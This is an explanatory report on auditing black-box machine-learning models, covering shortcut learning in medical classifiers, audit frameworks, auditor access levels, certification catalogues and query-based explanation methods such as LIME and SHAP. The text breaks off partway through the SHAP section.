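# Auditing black-box models with explanation and traceability methods

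## What an audit of a black-box model has to show

An algorithmic audit is a structured examination of an algorithmic system against stated criteria, ending in reported findings. The system is often a machine-learning model, a program whose decision rule was learned from past examples rather than written by a programmer. Lenders use such models to score applicants, and hospitals use them to read scans. An auditor can count a model's mistakes on cases with known answers, but the count doesn't show what the model has learned, whether it should have learned that, or where a fault came from. Explanation methods, which describe what a model's output depends on, can help auditors determine what it has learned. Traceability, the ability to follow an output back to the model version, data, code and human decisions that produced it, can help them find the source of a fault.

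### How a model gets its rule

In supervised learning, developers give the computer a set of labelled examples. For a lender, each example is a past borrower, with inputs x (debt history, occupation) and an outcome y (repaid or defaulted). Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, describe the usual procedure. Developers choose a family of candidate rules, such as decision trees, and a loss function l, which puts a number on how far a rule's prediction h(x) lies from the true outcome y. The computer then searches the family for the rule h with the smallest average loss over the n examples:

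R(h) = (1/n) × [ l(h(x₁), y₁) + … + l(h(xₙ), yₙ) ]

Under this formula, a model can use any pattern that lowers the average loss, whether it is a cause of default or an accident of how the bank kept its files. The labels can also mislead. Developers of pre-trial risk tools want to predict crime, but nobody measures crime directly, so they train on arrests, and arrest rates differ strongly by neighbourhood and race. A model could predict arrests perfectly and still be wrong about crime. The choice to minimise average loss also affects how accurate the model is for each group. In a synthetic example that Kirat and colleagues reproduce, the rule with the lowest average loss is right for 97% of a majority group and 58% of a minority. Minimising the loss of the worse-off group instead gives 83% and 82%.

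A loan officer can follow a small decision tree that fits on a page, but not a much larger model. Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* describes trained models made of millions of features with interdependent behaviours, and distinguishes two senses in which a model is a "black box". Its internals may be unknown or closed to the observer, or the observer may have access to them but find them too complex to understand. These problems need different remedies. If a bank publishes every weight of a neural network (the numbers that training adjusts), the model is no longer secret, but customers still can't understand it. A simple scorecard that the bank keeps secret is just as opaque to a refused applicant, but publishing it would be enough to fix that.

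### A good score for the wrong reason

A melanoma classifier shows why the learned rule matters even when the score is good. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 skin images, and it was approved as a medical device in Europe. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested it on 130 pigmented spots, 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas. The researchers photographed each spot with and without gentian violet, the ink surgeons use to mark skin, and then cropped the ink out of the images. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they published.

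| Images | Melanomas caught (of 23) | Benign moles cleared (of 107) |
|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 (95.7%) | 90 (84.1%) |
| Ink | 23 (100%) | 49 (45.8%) |
| Ink cropped out | 23 (100%) | 104 (97.2%) |

False alarms rose from 17 to 58 when there was ink on the skin, but the area under the ROC curve, a common summary measure, fell only from 0.969 to 0.922. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign mole.

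The make-up of the test set can hide the fault altogether. Suppose a hospital tests the classifier on an archive in which surgeons inked the melanomas and left the benign moles alone. On the study's figures it would classify 113 of the 130 spots correctly. Put the ink on the benign moles instead and the same classifier gets 71 right. A test set drawn from the same archive as the training images carries the same habits of marking, so a model that relies on ink scores well on it. Ink is a shortcut here: a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task and fails elsewhere. (Proving that a model uses a suspected shortcut takes an experiment, as it did in this case.)

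*The medical algorithmic audit* (2022) proposes an audit framework for clinical AI. In it, Liu, Glocker and colleagues count as algorithmic errors both inaccurate outputs and correct outputs that clearly result from a flawed decision process, because such a process indicates a high risk of future errors. On this view, the classifier makes an error even when it correctly flags a melanoma, if it does so because of the ink. They call a pattern of errors that recurs under particular conditions a failure mode. They add that performance may drop only in a subset of patients without showing in the average, and that human experience is a poor guide to where to look. Most human errors in reading medical images are failures of perception, such as an incomplete search of the image, whereas fatigue does not affect how software searches.

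A table of right and wrong answers does not reveal errors of this sort, so the auditor needs evidence about the model's process and a view on which processes are flawed. Relying on ink is clearly a flaw, since no dermatologist thinks it causes melanoma. It is much harder to judge whether a lender's model may rely on an applicant's postcode. From here on, validation includes that judgement and means checking that a model has learned relationships fit for its intended use, as well as that it scores well.

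### One refused loan

Writers loosely use several related terms for what an auditor might ask for. Mittelstadt warns that the field has no broadly agreed definitions, and prefers "interpretability" for much of what others call explainability. The definitions below mostly follow *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), and are applied to an invented case in which a bank's model turns down an applicant.

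| Term | Meaning | What it supplies in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Information about the system's design, data, testing and use is available | Documents on what the model is for, how the bank tested it and who is responsible for it |
| Explainability | People can understand what an output depends on | Existing debt and postcode did most to push the score below the cut-off |
| Traceability | Someone can follow the output back to its origins | The model version that ran that day, the applicant's data as the model received it, the training data, the approval |
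| Auditability | Outsiders can assess the system systematically against set standards | Logs and access arrangements good enough for someone outside the bank to check the rest |
| Validation | The learned relationships suit the intended use | Evidence that debt and postcode predict default among current applicants, and a judgement on whether the bank may use them |
| Audit | An examination against criteria, with findings | A reported finding that the refusal did or did not meet the lending rules |

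Verma and colleagues hold that a system can be auditable without being inherently transparent or explainable, though both properties help. A bank can keep its model secret from the public and still show everything to an examiner under a confidentiality agreement.

Traceability has a narrow and a broad sense. The software standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, which *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes, defines it as the degree to which people can establish a relationship between things such as requirements, system elements and tests. A ticket number linking a model version to a dataset would partly meet that definition. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) want enough information to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. *Outlining Traceability* (2021)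 goes further and asks how the system came to be built and for what purpose. An audit of the refused loan needs the broad sense, because a ticket number would not reveal that a bank had built its model to rank marketing leads and then wrongly used it to refuse credit.

### Why an auditor needs both explanations and records

Suppose an explanation method finds that postcode contributed most to the application's rejection. The auditor now knows something about the rule, but not how postcode got into it. The developers may have chosen it and won approval from a risk committee, or they may have removed it and a later software change put it back. The explanation is the same in both cases, so the auditor cannot tell from it whether postcode's use calls for an argument about policy or a repair.

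The melanoma study had this gap. Heat maps, which shade an image according to how much each part affects the score, linked the blue ink to the false alarms. The researchers could only conjecture that the fault arose because ink may have been more common on the melanomas in the training images. Someone with those images and their labels could settle this by counting how often ink appears with each label.

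Records have the opposite weakness, because they show what the developers did but not what the model learned. Even if a bank's files are perfect and show that developers deleted postcode before training, the model may still have recovered the neighbourhood from other columns, such as the applicant's branch. The files can't show whether it did, because nobody wrote the rule down, so someone has to examine the model.

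The two kinds of evidence also depend on each other. Mittelstadt points out that nobody can compute an explanation of a past decision unless the right data survives. Ojewale and colleagues give the example of a fictional bank whose chat assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. When the customer complains months after the launch, investigators need to know which model version was live, which prompt templates and settings it used, and who had approved them. According to Ojewale and colleagues, these facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads in many real deployments. An auditor who explains the current version may be explaining a different model from the one that advised the customer.

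Mittelstadt allows that a model's workings may not matter where errors do little harm or where predictive performance is the only concern. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* goes further and treats auditing as a possible substitute for explanation, because the auditor can test directly whether the system is accurate or discriminates, without relying on the developer's account of it. This works for criteria about outcomes, such as equal refusal rates, but less well for criteria about the grounds of a decision. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) observe in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a system can pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning.

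### What the auditor may see

An auditor's access determines how much of this evidence they can gather. Casper and colleagues distinguish four levels of access. With black-box, or query, access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a language model uses to pick its next word. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the weights and internal computations, and retrain the model to see what else it can do. Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as source code, documentation, training data, and the developer's own test results.

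Sources differ on whether white-box access includes training data, which matters a lot for tracing faults. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes it, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says white-box access typically leaves it out. This report uses the narrower meaning, which is more useful because an auditor may have every weight of the melanoma classifier and still be unable to count the inked images.

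*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that any audit needs at least query access, because it yields concrete evidence about the system being examined. Casper and colleagues argue that this evidence is limited. The possible inputs are too many to cover, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks to try. Queries also cannot separate a model from the filters around it, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs it covers without fixing the flaw. The two positions are compatible because query access is necessary but, for many questions, insufficient. Brundage and colleagues describe black-box access as typical of current third-party evaluations, which puts current practice near the minimum.

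The social media platform X published code from its recommender, the system that decides which posts a user sees, but did not give outsiders the working system. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) works through the roughly 615,000 published lines, starting from the user's timeline and following each decision back towards its sources. Thirteen times, the audit reached something that the live system depends on but the release lacks, such as a model, a list of labels or a configuration value. For instance, one line reduces the score of posts from accounts that the viewer does not follow. The factor in the code is 0.75, but X can override it in production, so a reader can tell that the penalty exists but not how large it is. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it published. Documents are therefore also a weak basis for an audit if the auditor cannot query the system.

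### Who audits, and what the word covers

Internal auditors belong to the organisation that builds or runs the system. They can reach design documents and engineers, but Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard their work as credible, partly because the results are seldom shared outside the organisation. Commissioned auditors are outsiders whom the organisation hires. Independent auditors, who may be researchers, civil society groups or officially designated bodies, should have no obligations to the organisation. Brundage and colleagues describe the same problem with insiders and add that third parties often have credibility but lack access. They propose giving independent auditors deep access under secure conditions, with disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before anyone moves between auditor and company. As long as the audited company pays, commissioned and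 independent auditors differ only in degree.

An auditor hired by a company can still criticize it. Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and the final report, published in July 2020, described some of the company's decisions as "significant setbacks for civil rights". Its chief operating officer answered that the company would not make every change the auditors had called for. The German Marshall Fund attributes the weakness to the lack of a standard fixed in advance and of any means of making the company act. The audit dealt more with policy than with algorithms, but an algorithmic audit could fail in the same way. The Fund worries more about "audit-washing", where a firm gains false assurance from a review too weak to find anything.

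The German Marshall Fund finds no settled understanding of what an "algorithmic audit" is. Laws that call for one may mean either a self-assessment or a rigorous review by independent examiners with full data. The Fund considers an assessment weaker than an audit because it measures a firm against the firm's own goals, whereas Brundage and colleagues treat audits as one kind of assessment. Verma and colleagues include independence in their definition of an audit but then describe internal audits at length.

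Here, an audit means a structured examination against stated criteria that ends in reported findings. This definition does not specify who carries out the audit or with what access, so the audit's report has to state both. The definition also requires criteria that can be met or failed. For the bank, one criterion might be that the model does not use neighbourhood as a stand-in for ethnicity, which the auditor checks on the model itself. Another might be that a named person approved the version that refused the loan, which the auditor checks in the files.

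## The steps of an audit

The bank's auditor now has two criteria, one about neighbourhood and one about approval, and needs a sequence of steps. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, proposed one with five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The researchers, most of them at Google, wrote it for internal auditors who examine a product before launch. An outside auditor can follow the same sequence, provided the company hands over the documents.

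### From scoping to reflection

Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with an invented consultancy that builds both a smile detector, which triggers the camera in a photo booth, and a screening tool for child abuse.

In **scoping**, the auditors receive a description of the product's requirements and a statement of the principles the company has committed to. They hardly touch the system. They ask what it is for, whom it will affect and how similar systems have fared, then write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. The photo booth could at worst exclude or annoy customers, while an ineffective abuse model could lead to a child's death or separate a family that should have stayed together.

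**Mapping** establishes who built the system and how its parts fit together. Auditors interview the engineers, list who contributed what, and review any surviving records of earlier versions. The interviews matter because some decisions leave little trace. For example, whether to tolerate more false alarms or more missed cases is a question of values, but it may appear in the code only as a cut-off. The auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each before any failure occurs. For the smile detector, the list includes failures affecting customers with autism and customers from cultures with other norms about smiling.

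During **artifact collection**, the auditors gather the documents and make a checklist of what exists and what is missing. Two of the most useful documents are the datasheet, which describes how a dataset came about and what it contains, and the model card, which describes a model's intended use and its performance for different groups. The smile detector's developers trained it on CelebA, a public collection of face images, and the datasheet shows that about 78% of the people in the collection were 45 or younger. Even before querying the model, the auditor therefore has a reason to test it on older faces. The auditors may write missing documents themselves or make the product team write them. A document written for the audit relies on the memory of people with a stake in the result, so it deserves less weight than one written at the time.

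In **testing**, the auditors go through the FMEA's highest-ranked risks in order, using inputs chosen to trigger each failure. For the abuse tool, they might submit made-up family profiles and vary the traits that correlate with race or income, to see whether the model has learned to associate these with abuse. They record the results and rate each risk high, medium or low by its likelihood and severity.

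In the **reflection** stage, auditors compare the results with the expectations from the first stage. They and the engineers then write a plan for fixing the problems they found. The consultancy might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces, leave the automatic trigger off by default, and cancel the abuse tool. The auditors also assemble a design history file, an idea borrowed from the medical device industry, where US federal law requires makers to keep evidence of each design decision. The file should let someone reconstruct the key decisions later, and the audit report summarizes it.

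This procedure provides much better records than explanations. Nearly every stage produces documents, but only testing examines what the model has learned, and Raji and colleagues name no explanation method for testing. They also measure the product against the company's own principles, and the German Marshall Fund ranked assessments below audits because assessments do this.

### The medical version

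Liu and colleagues keep the five stages but change much of what happens in them. Scoping is narrower because medical systems share a general aim, so the auditor can concentrate on two statements. The statement of intended use, which regulators require, describes what the system is for, which patients it covers and who operates it. The statement of intended impact describes what should improve if the system works. The developer writes the statement of intended use, but the hospital is better placed to write the statement of intended impact, because two hospitals may buy the same software for different reasons.

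When a model has a fault, the developer can change it, whereas a hospital can usually change only how its staff use the model. Liu and colleagues therefore give each its own tasks.

| Stage | Developer | Hospital or other user |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Defines the intended use and anticipates the impact | Checks the intended use against its own plans and defines the impact it wants |
| Mapping | Lists known risks, including those evident from unpublished tests and the training data | Maps the care pathway before and after the model, the relevant patient groups and the likely odd inputs |
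| Artifact collection | Supplies datasheets for the training and test data | Writes a datasheet for the data the model meets in use |
| Testing | Tries to make the model fail | Does the same where its access allows |
| Reflection | Retrains the model, moves its cut-off or changes its intended use | Adds human checks, limits the model's use or withdraws it |

Both parties also review individual errors and compare results across groups of patients. A hospital that audits alone must also distinguish faults in the algorithm, which it cannot fix, from those it can fix in the images it supplies or the way its staff use the output.

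The FMEA gives each risk a score, the risk priority number, based on up to three ratings: how severe the consequences are, how often the failure occurs, and how likely staff are to catch it before it does harm. Liu and colleagues take their example from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2022), who audited a system that looks for hip fractures in X-rays. The auditors rated severity from 1 (no injury and no intervention needed) to 4 (possible injury or death, and an extreme loss of trust), and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). They left out the third rating because staff could not easily have detected most of the failures, so nearly every risk would have received the same value.

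Engineers usually score a risk by multiplying its severity by its frequency. If the model misses a fracture and the patient goes home, the severity is 4. If the hospital expects this at most once in six months, the frequency is 1, so the score is 4. A nuisance that happens several times a day and never needs any intervention has a severity of 1 and a frequency of 4, so it also scores 4, although no hospital would treat the two as equally urgent. Liu and colleagues warn that the score does not measure safety and that nobody should set a pass mark on it. They use it only to decide which risks to examine first, and even for that, the auditor should look at the severity rating separately because of ties like this one. The ratings are provisional. If testing showed that the model missed fractures several times a day, the frequency would rise to 4 and the score to 16.

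### Three kinds of test in the hip-fracture audit and elsewhere

The hip-fracture system was a strong candidate for deployment because it had outperformed radiologists overall. It was meant to detect fractures at the top of the thigh bone, so that patients could then be admitted to an orthopaedic team and have more scans if necessary. The hospital hoped for quicker surgery and less unnecessary imaging. Besides query access, the auditor had the model itself, the validation and test images, saliency maps for these cases (heat maps like those in the melanoma study), and documents on the design and earlier tests.

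Testing starts with what Liu and colleagues call exploratory error analysis. The auditor reviews every false alarm and missed case, compares them with correctly classified cases, and looks for anything the errors have in common. Explanation methods help by suggesting what the model may have responded to, but Liu and colleagues do not consider them powerful enough to assess a risk on their own.

The hip system had missed a fracture that was extremely obvious to a human reader, and many of its errors involved abnormal bones or joints, such as those deformed by Paget's disease. The dataset had no label for such abnormalities, so the audit team labelled all the hips that had them and calculated the error rate for that group. It was 50%, compared with 2.5% in the whole dataset.

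These figures also show why the average error rate did not reveal the problem. A group with a 50% error rate adds half its share of the cases to the overall error rate, so the abnormal hips could have made up at most 5% of the dataset. If they made up 1%, the model's error rate on the other hips would be about 2.0%, and removing the whole group would barely change the overall rate.

The count shows where the model is weak but not why. The training images may have included too few deformed bones, or the model may mistake a deformity for a break. A developer would want to know which before retraining the model, but the hospital can act without knowing. Liu and colleagues mention monitoring false alarms in these patients more closely and, if the pattern is confirmed, narrowing the model's intended use to exclude them. They also point out that exclusion may leave some groups of patients with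 worse care than others.

Subgroup testing compares a model's performance across groups. Some groups, such as those defined by age, sex or place of treatment, come from the table of patient characteristics that most medical studies include. Liu and colleagues reproduce such results for a system that detects diabetic eye disease. The system wrongly flagged about 27% of the eyes that needed no referral in two Singapore studies, but 8% at the Royal Victoria Eye and Ear Hospital.

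Auditors will think of some groups only if they know the clinical task. One model detected pneumothorax, or air around the lung, in chest X-rays with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.87. Many of the patients with pneumothorax already had a chest drain to treat it. The AUC was 0.94 for images with drains and 0.77 for those without. The model had partly learned to detect drains, so it did worse on untreated patients, who have the most to gain from a diagnosis.

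An auditor who compares enough groups will find differences that are due to chance. With 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false finding, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. Real differences are also harder to detect in small groups. Liu and colleagues therefore treat subgroup results as leads that the auditor should confirm in a large enough sample.

The third kind is adversarial testing, in which auditors try to make the model fail. In security work, they imitate an attacker. In medicine, they change something in the input and watch the output, which Liu and colleagues compare to asking "what if." Researchers used several such tests on a model that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. They found that the position of the patient's shoulders and the left and right markers on the image could mislead the model, which should not use either.

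### Deciding in advance what counts as a fault

Raji and colleagues ask how close to parity a classifier must come to be acceptable, but only when they reach the repair plan, and they leave the question open. By then everyone knows the results, and a company whose approval rates differ by eight percentage points between groups has an obvious reason to find a gap of ten acceptable.

Explanations are even easier to interpret generously after the fact. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes mistakes that auditors from the testing company TÜV Austria have met in practice. Some developers had become overconfident because an explanation method showed their model focusing on the centre of the object it was supposed to recognise. Others had looked mainly at cases that met their expectations. A heat map that lights up around the hip looks reassuring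 to anyone who hopes the fracture detector works. An auditor who has written down beforehand that the model should respond to a break in the bone, and not to the type of scanner or the way the patient is lying, can see that the same heat map settles very little and that another test is necessary. The break, the position of the leg and the deformities of Paget's disease are all in that part of the image.

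*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives this advice a mathematical form by treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor turns the requirement into a function g of the model f and calls the model compliant if g(f) ≤ 0. If the bank's approval rates for two groups may differ by at most five percentage points, the function is:

g(f) = |approval rate for group 1 − approval rate for group 2| − 0.05

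Suppose the auditor submits 200 applications from each group, and the model approves 60% of the first and 52% of the second. The measured gap is 8 points, 3 above the limit. But with samples of this size, the gap has a standard error of about 5 points, so a compliant model could easily have produced it. The bank therefore passes if the auditor presumes that it complies, because the evidence is too weak to overturn that presumption, but fails if it has to prove its compliance. With 5,000 applications from each group, the standard error falls to about 1 point, and the bank fails under either presumption if the gap is still 8 points.

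The choice of presumption affects what a company will disclose. If auditors presume compliance, a company gains by handing over as little data as possible. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The city's rules ask for enough data for a "statistically significant" result but don't specify what the auditor should presume. According to the paper, a test can give significant grounds for rejecting a presumption but never for confirming it. So if auditors presume compliance, no amount of data can give a fair employer the significant result the rules ask for.

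Approval rates describe outcomes, but an auditor can write a criterion for a learned relationship in the same way. The bank might require that a change of postcode alone never moves an applicant's score by more than 2 points:

g(f) = (largest change in score between two applications that differ only in postcode) − 2

A single pair of applications whose scores differ by 5 points proves a fault, but the audit can't prove compliance even if a thousand pairs show smaller differences, because an untested pair may differ by more. The criterion also misses a model that infers the neighbourhood from the applicant's branch. If the bank wants to detect that too, it needs a second criterion.

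Schweighofer and colleagues' certification procedure for TÜV Austria similarly requires the developer to define the application domain and set minimum performance requirements before testing. The domain definition includes the conditions of use, the technical requirements for inputs, and a procedure for drawing test cases that an outsider could repeat. The auditor then tests the performance requirements on cases drawn independently from the domain. In one example, a product must decide correctly at least 99% of the time. A model that is right exactly 99% of the time has slightly more than a 5% chance of completing 298 cases without an error, so it takes 299 cases without an error to support the requirement at the usual 5% level. Demanding the same assurance for patients with deformed hips would take 299 deformed hips. If one hip in a hundred is deformed, the auditor would have to collect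 about 30,000 hips to find them.

Auditors cannot specify every criterion in advance. The hip-fracture audit found its most important problem through an open-ended review of errors, and a strict list of criteria might have missed it. But the team noticed and measured the pattern in the same dataset, and patterns chosen because they are striking are often weaker in new data. The sensible course is to explore freely, record any pattern found as a new criterion, and test it on new cases. The gap between 2.5% and 50% is so wide that it would probably remain, though the 50% figure might fall.

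### How much access the auditor needs

The hip-fracture auditor had the model, its test data and its documents. Few outsiders get that much access, and researchers disagree about how much outside auditors should insist on.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* compares access to four things: the training data, the training procedure, the model's structure without its weights, and the finished model. Each can be useful. For example, an early look at Facebook's procedure for ranking posts might have led someone to question its choice, around 2017, to give emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The paper makes query access to the finished model the minimum mainly because one dataset or procedure can produce many models, which may differ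 in accuracy and fairness, so only the finished model shows how the system will behave. Query access also lets the company keep its code and data private, lets the auditor try situations that have not yet arisen, and allows the same test to be used on the next version even if its design has changed completely.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also notes that queries cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. A test of overall rates will not show whether the model treated a particular applicant unreasonably, and it may not show the company how to fix a fault. The paper agrees with Casper and colleagues, who criticize query-only audits, that grey-box and white-box methods can reveal more about how to fix faults. How much access to add remains in dispute. The paper considers full access to the whole development process often unnecessary and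 warns that it can expose trade secrets and security weaknesses.

Liu and colleagues defend query access more strongly. They think that testing new cases and seeing the outputs provides most of the benefit of having the code and weights. They give access to the full training data a low priority, because errors on training data have little to do with errors in use, and would rather have the datasheet. Their view is reasonable for an auditor who wants to find failures. A hospital with only query access could have discovered the melanoma classifier's problem by photographing moles with and without ink. Their view is less convincing for an auditor who has to say where a failure came from, since a datasheet is unlikely to record how often ink and melanoma appeared together.

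Testing the bank's two criteria requires different access for the same reason. The auditor can test the effect of postcode with queries alone if postcode is an input. To test whether neighbourhood affects the model's output through other inputs, the auditor needs at least the list of inputs, which comes with the model's structure. To test the approval criterion, the auditor needs the files.

The auditor also needs to know whether the audited model is the one in use, because a company could show the auditor a well-behaved version and run another. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes black-box results as guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. This seems too strong, since the paper leaves to future work how to guarantee that audit evidence matches the deployed system. Detecting a substitution requires a reliable record of which version answered the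 auditor's queries and which answered the customers', so even an audit based only on queries depends on some traceability.

### Audit catalogues and standards

Raji et al. and Liu et al. offer frameworks that any auditor can adapt. Certification bodies need more uniform frameworks, so that two auditors who examine the same system reach the same result. Much of the work on these has taken place in Germany and Austria, where TÜV organisations have long inspected cars and industrial equipment.

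The German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) first covered AI in its *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, which adds criteria for machine learning to C5, the office's general cloud security catalogue. The criteria include data quality, data management, explainability and bias, and apply from development through to operation. In October 2021 the BSI held a workshop in Berlin with the association of TÜV organisations and the research institute Fraunhofer HHI. The resulting white paper, *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus et al., 2022), introduced the Certification Readiness Matrix, which the BSI's summary describes as a way to assess how auditable different uses of AI are and to compare them over time. The matrix thus measures a field's readiness for audits before anyone certifies a particular system in it.

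TÜV Austria's catalogue, which Schweighofer and colleagues present in its 2025 form, is for auditing individual systems. It covers software security, ethics, data privacy and the functioning of the model. The functional part has 13 areas that follow a system's life from the first business case to its documentation for users, and one of these areas is explanation. Developers should use explanation methods while they build the model, to find possible failure modes and to detect data leakage, where information from the test cases has slipped into training. Schweighofer and colleagues object to the common practice of showing users explanations as a sign of how far to trust a prediction, because a method that estimates the model's uncertainty is the right tool for that.

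Several areas of the audit deal with traceability. Developers must document where data came from and who labelled it, make every step of data preparation reproducible, and track the whole training process. These requirements matter because the auditors found faults that are easier to detect in records than by querying the model. Some developers had put images from the same video into both the training and the test set, which inflates the test score. Others had trained and tested a system only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland but planned to sell it across Europe. Some systems did not log when a fallback had taken over from the model, so nobody could trace those errors.

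The certificate has no official standing under the EU's AI Act. Schweighofer and colleagues state that it is neither part of an accredited scheme nor the assessment that the Act requires, though they expect their approach to meet the coming standards. The catalogue has continued to grow. In December 2026, TRUSTIFAI, TÜV Austria's joint venture for AI testing, reported 56 test categories in its pressetext release *Geprüfte KI-Sicherheit statt Black Box*. The TÜV organisations have also finished a pilot phase for a joint certificate, with participants including the police of Baden-Württemberg, and will start regular operation in 2027, according to *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, published in "manage it". Customers can choose among three modules, and how much evidence they must supply depends on the use and its risks.

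The BSI, meanwhile, has moved from catalogues for particular fields to a general one. In 2025 it issued one for generative AI in public administration and another for AI in finance, both of which the security consultancy usd describes in *New BSI Criteria Catalogues*. In July 2026 it published a draft of its AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture, or A5, and invited comments until 31 August. usd's *A5* (2026) reports that the first criteria form a baseline module for any technology and any application. The audit method follows that of C5 and rests on ISAE 3000, an international standard that accountants use for assurance on matters other than past financial statements. (The standard also determines how much assurance an auditor may express in the report.)

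Using an established assurance standard should make audits by different firms easier to compare, but it does not settle what a particular model should have learned. General criteria can require a company to state a model's intended use, keep records and explain its outputs. Someone who knows the task has to add the criteria specific to each system, for example that a fracture detector should work on bones deformed by Paget's disease, or that a credit model should ignore the applicant's branch. TÜV Austria requires developers to add such criteria when they define the application domain.

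## Explaining a model by querying it

Several explanation methods need only query access to the bank's model. Most of them change some inputs and observe how the output changes. They differ in which inputs they change and what values they substitute, and these choices can greatly affect the explanation.

An invented model, small enough to check by hand, illustrates how this works. It uses two yes-or-no inputs to estimate the probability that an applicant will default. The inputs are whether the applicant has high debt and whether they live in a "flagged" postcode, meaning one with many past defaults.

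| | Other postcode | Flagged postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| High debt | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The model's scores, written as f(debt, postcode), are f(0,0) = 0.2, f(1,0) = 0.5, f(0,1) = 0.3 and f(1,1) = 0.9. The bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.6, and it has refused an applicant with high debt and a flagged postcode.

### Partial dependence

The partial dependence of a model on one input is its average output when the auditor sets that input to the same value v for everybody and leaves the rest of each application alone. With n applicants, whose other inputs are z₁ to zₙ:

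PD(v) = (1/n) × [ f(v, z₁) + … + f(v, zₙ) ]

If half the applicants live in flagged postcodes, changing everyone's debt from low to high raises the average prediction from 0.25 to 0.70. Changing everyone's postcode from unflagged to flagged raises it from 0.35 to 0.60.

The average effect of a flagged postcode is therefore 0.25, although it adds only 0.1 for people with low debt and 0.4 for people with high debt. If it instead raised the score by 0.2 for half the applicants and lowered it by 0.2 for the other half, the partial dependence would be flat, and an auditor who looked only at the average would conclude that the model does not use postcode. Drawing a separate curve for each applicant would reveal the effect.

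The formula can also produce impossible applicants. Setting everyone's age to 20, for example, creates 20-year-olds with thirty years of employment, and the model's scores for them may mean little. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, nevertheless defend this way of averaging. Applicants with high debt may also live in different places from the rest, so comparing the two groups' scores mixes the effects of debt and postcode. Setting everyone's debt to a chosen value leaves their postcodes unchanged, which isolates the effect of debt on the model's score. This doesn't establish whether debt causes people to default.

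### LIME

Partial dependence describes the model in general, whereas a refused applicant wants to know about one decision. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) for this purpose. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting random words from a text, and queries the model on each. It then fits a simple model g, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the answers, and counts copies close to the original more heavily. In symbols, LIME looks for the g that minimises

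L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² and π(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

Here x is the original case, z is an altered copy and D is the distance between them. The width σ determines how quickly a copy loses influence as D grows. The explanation consists of the fitted weights, and Ω penalises complicated explanations.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts. The explanations showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host", which are a shortcut like the surgical ink. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

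LIME's weights depend on σ, which has no obviously correct value. If switching off an input in the two-input model means setting it to 0, there are only four possible copies of the refused applicant. When σ is so large that all four count equally, debt gets a weight of 0.45 and postcode 0.25, and the fit predicts 0.825 for the applicant, whom the model scores at 0.9. When σ is so small that the copy with both inputs switched off hardly counts, the weights approach 0.60 for debt and 0.40 for postcode.

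Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. First, if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, no weighted sum will describe it well, though an auditor can measure and report how badly the sum fits the sampled copies. Second, an explanation can only use the features it starts with. If a model calls sepia photographs "retro", it is responding to the colour of the whole image, which a list of important patches can't express. LIME also samples at random, so two runs on the same applicant can differ. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in fitting these explanations.

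### Shapley shares

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) objected that LIME's weighting is a rule of thumb and that its weights need not add up to the prediction. Their alternative, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a 1953 formula from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. SHAP treats the inputs as the members and the difference between the applicant's score and a starting score as the earnings.

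Let v(S) be the model's output when the inputs in the set S have the applicant's values and the others have baseline values. With M inputs, the share of input i is a weighted sum over every set S that leaves i out:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

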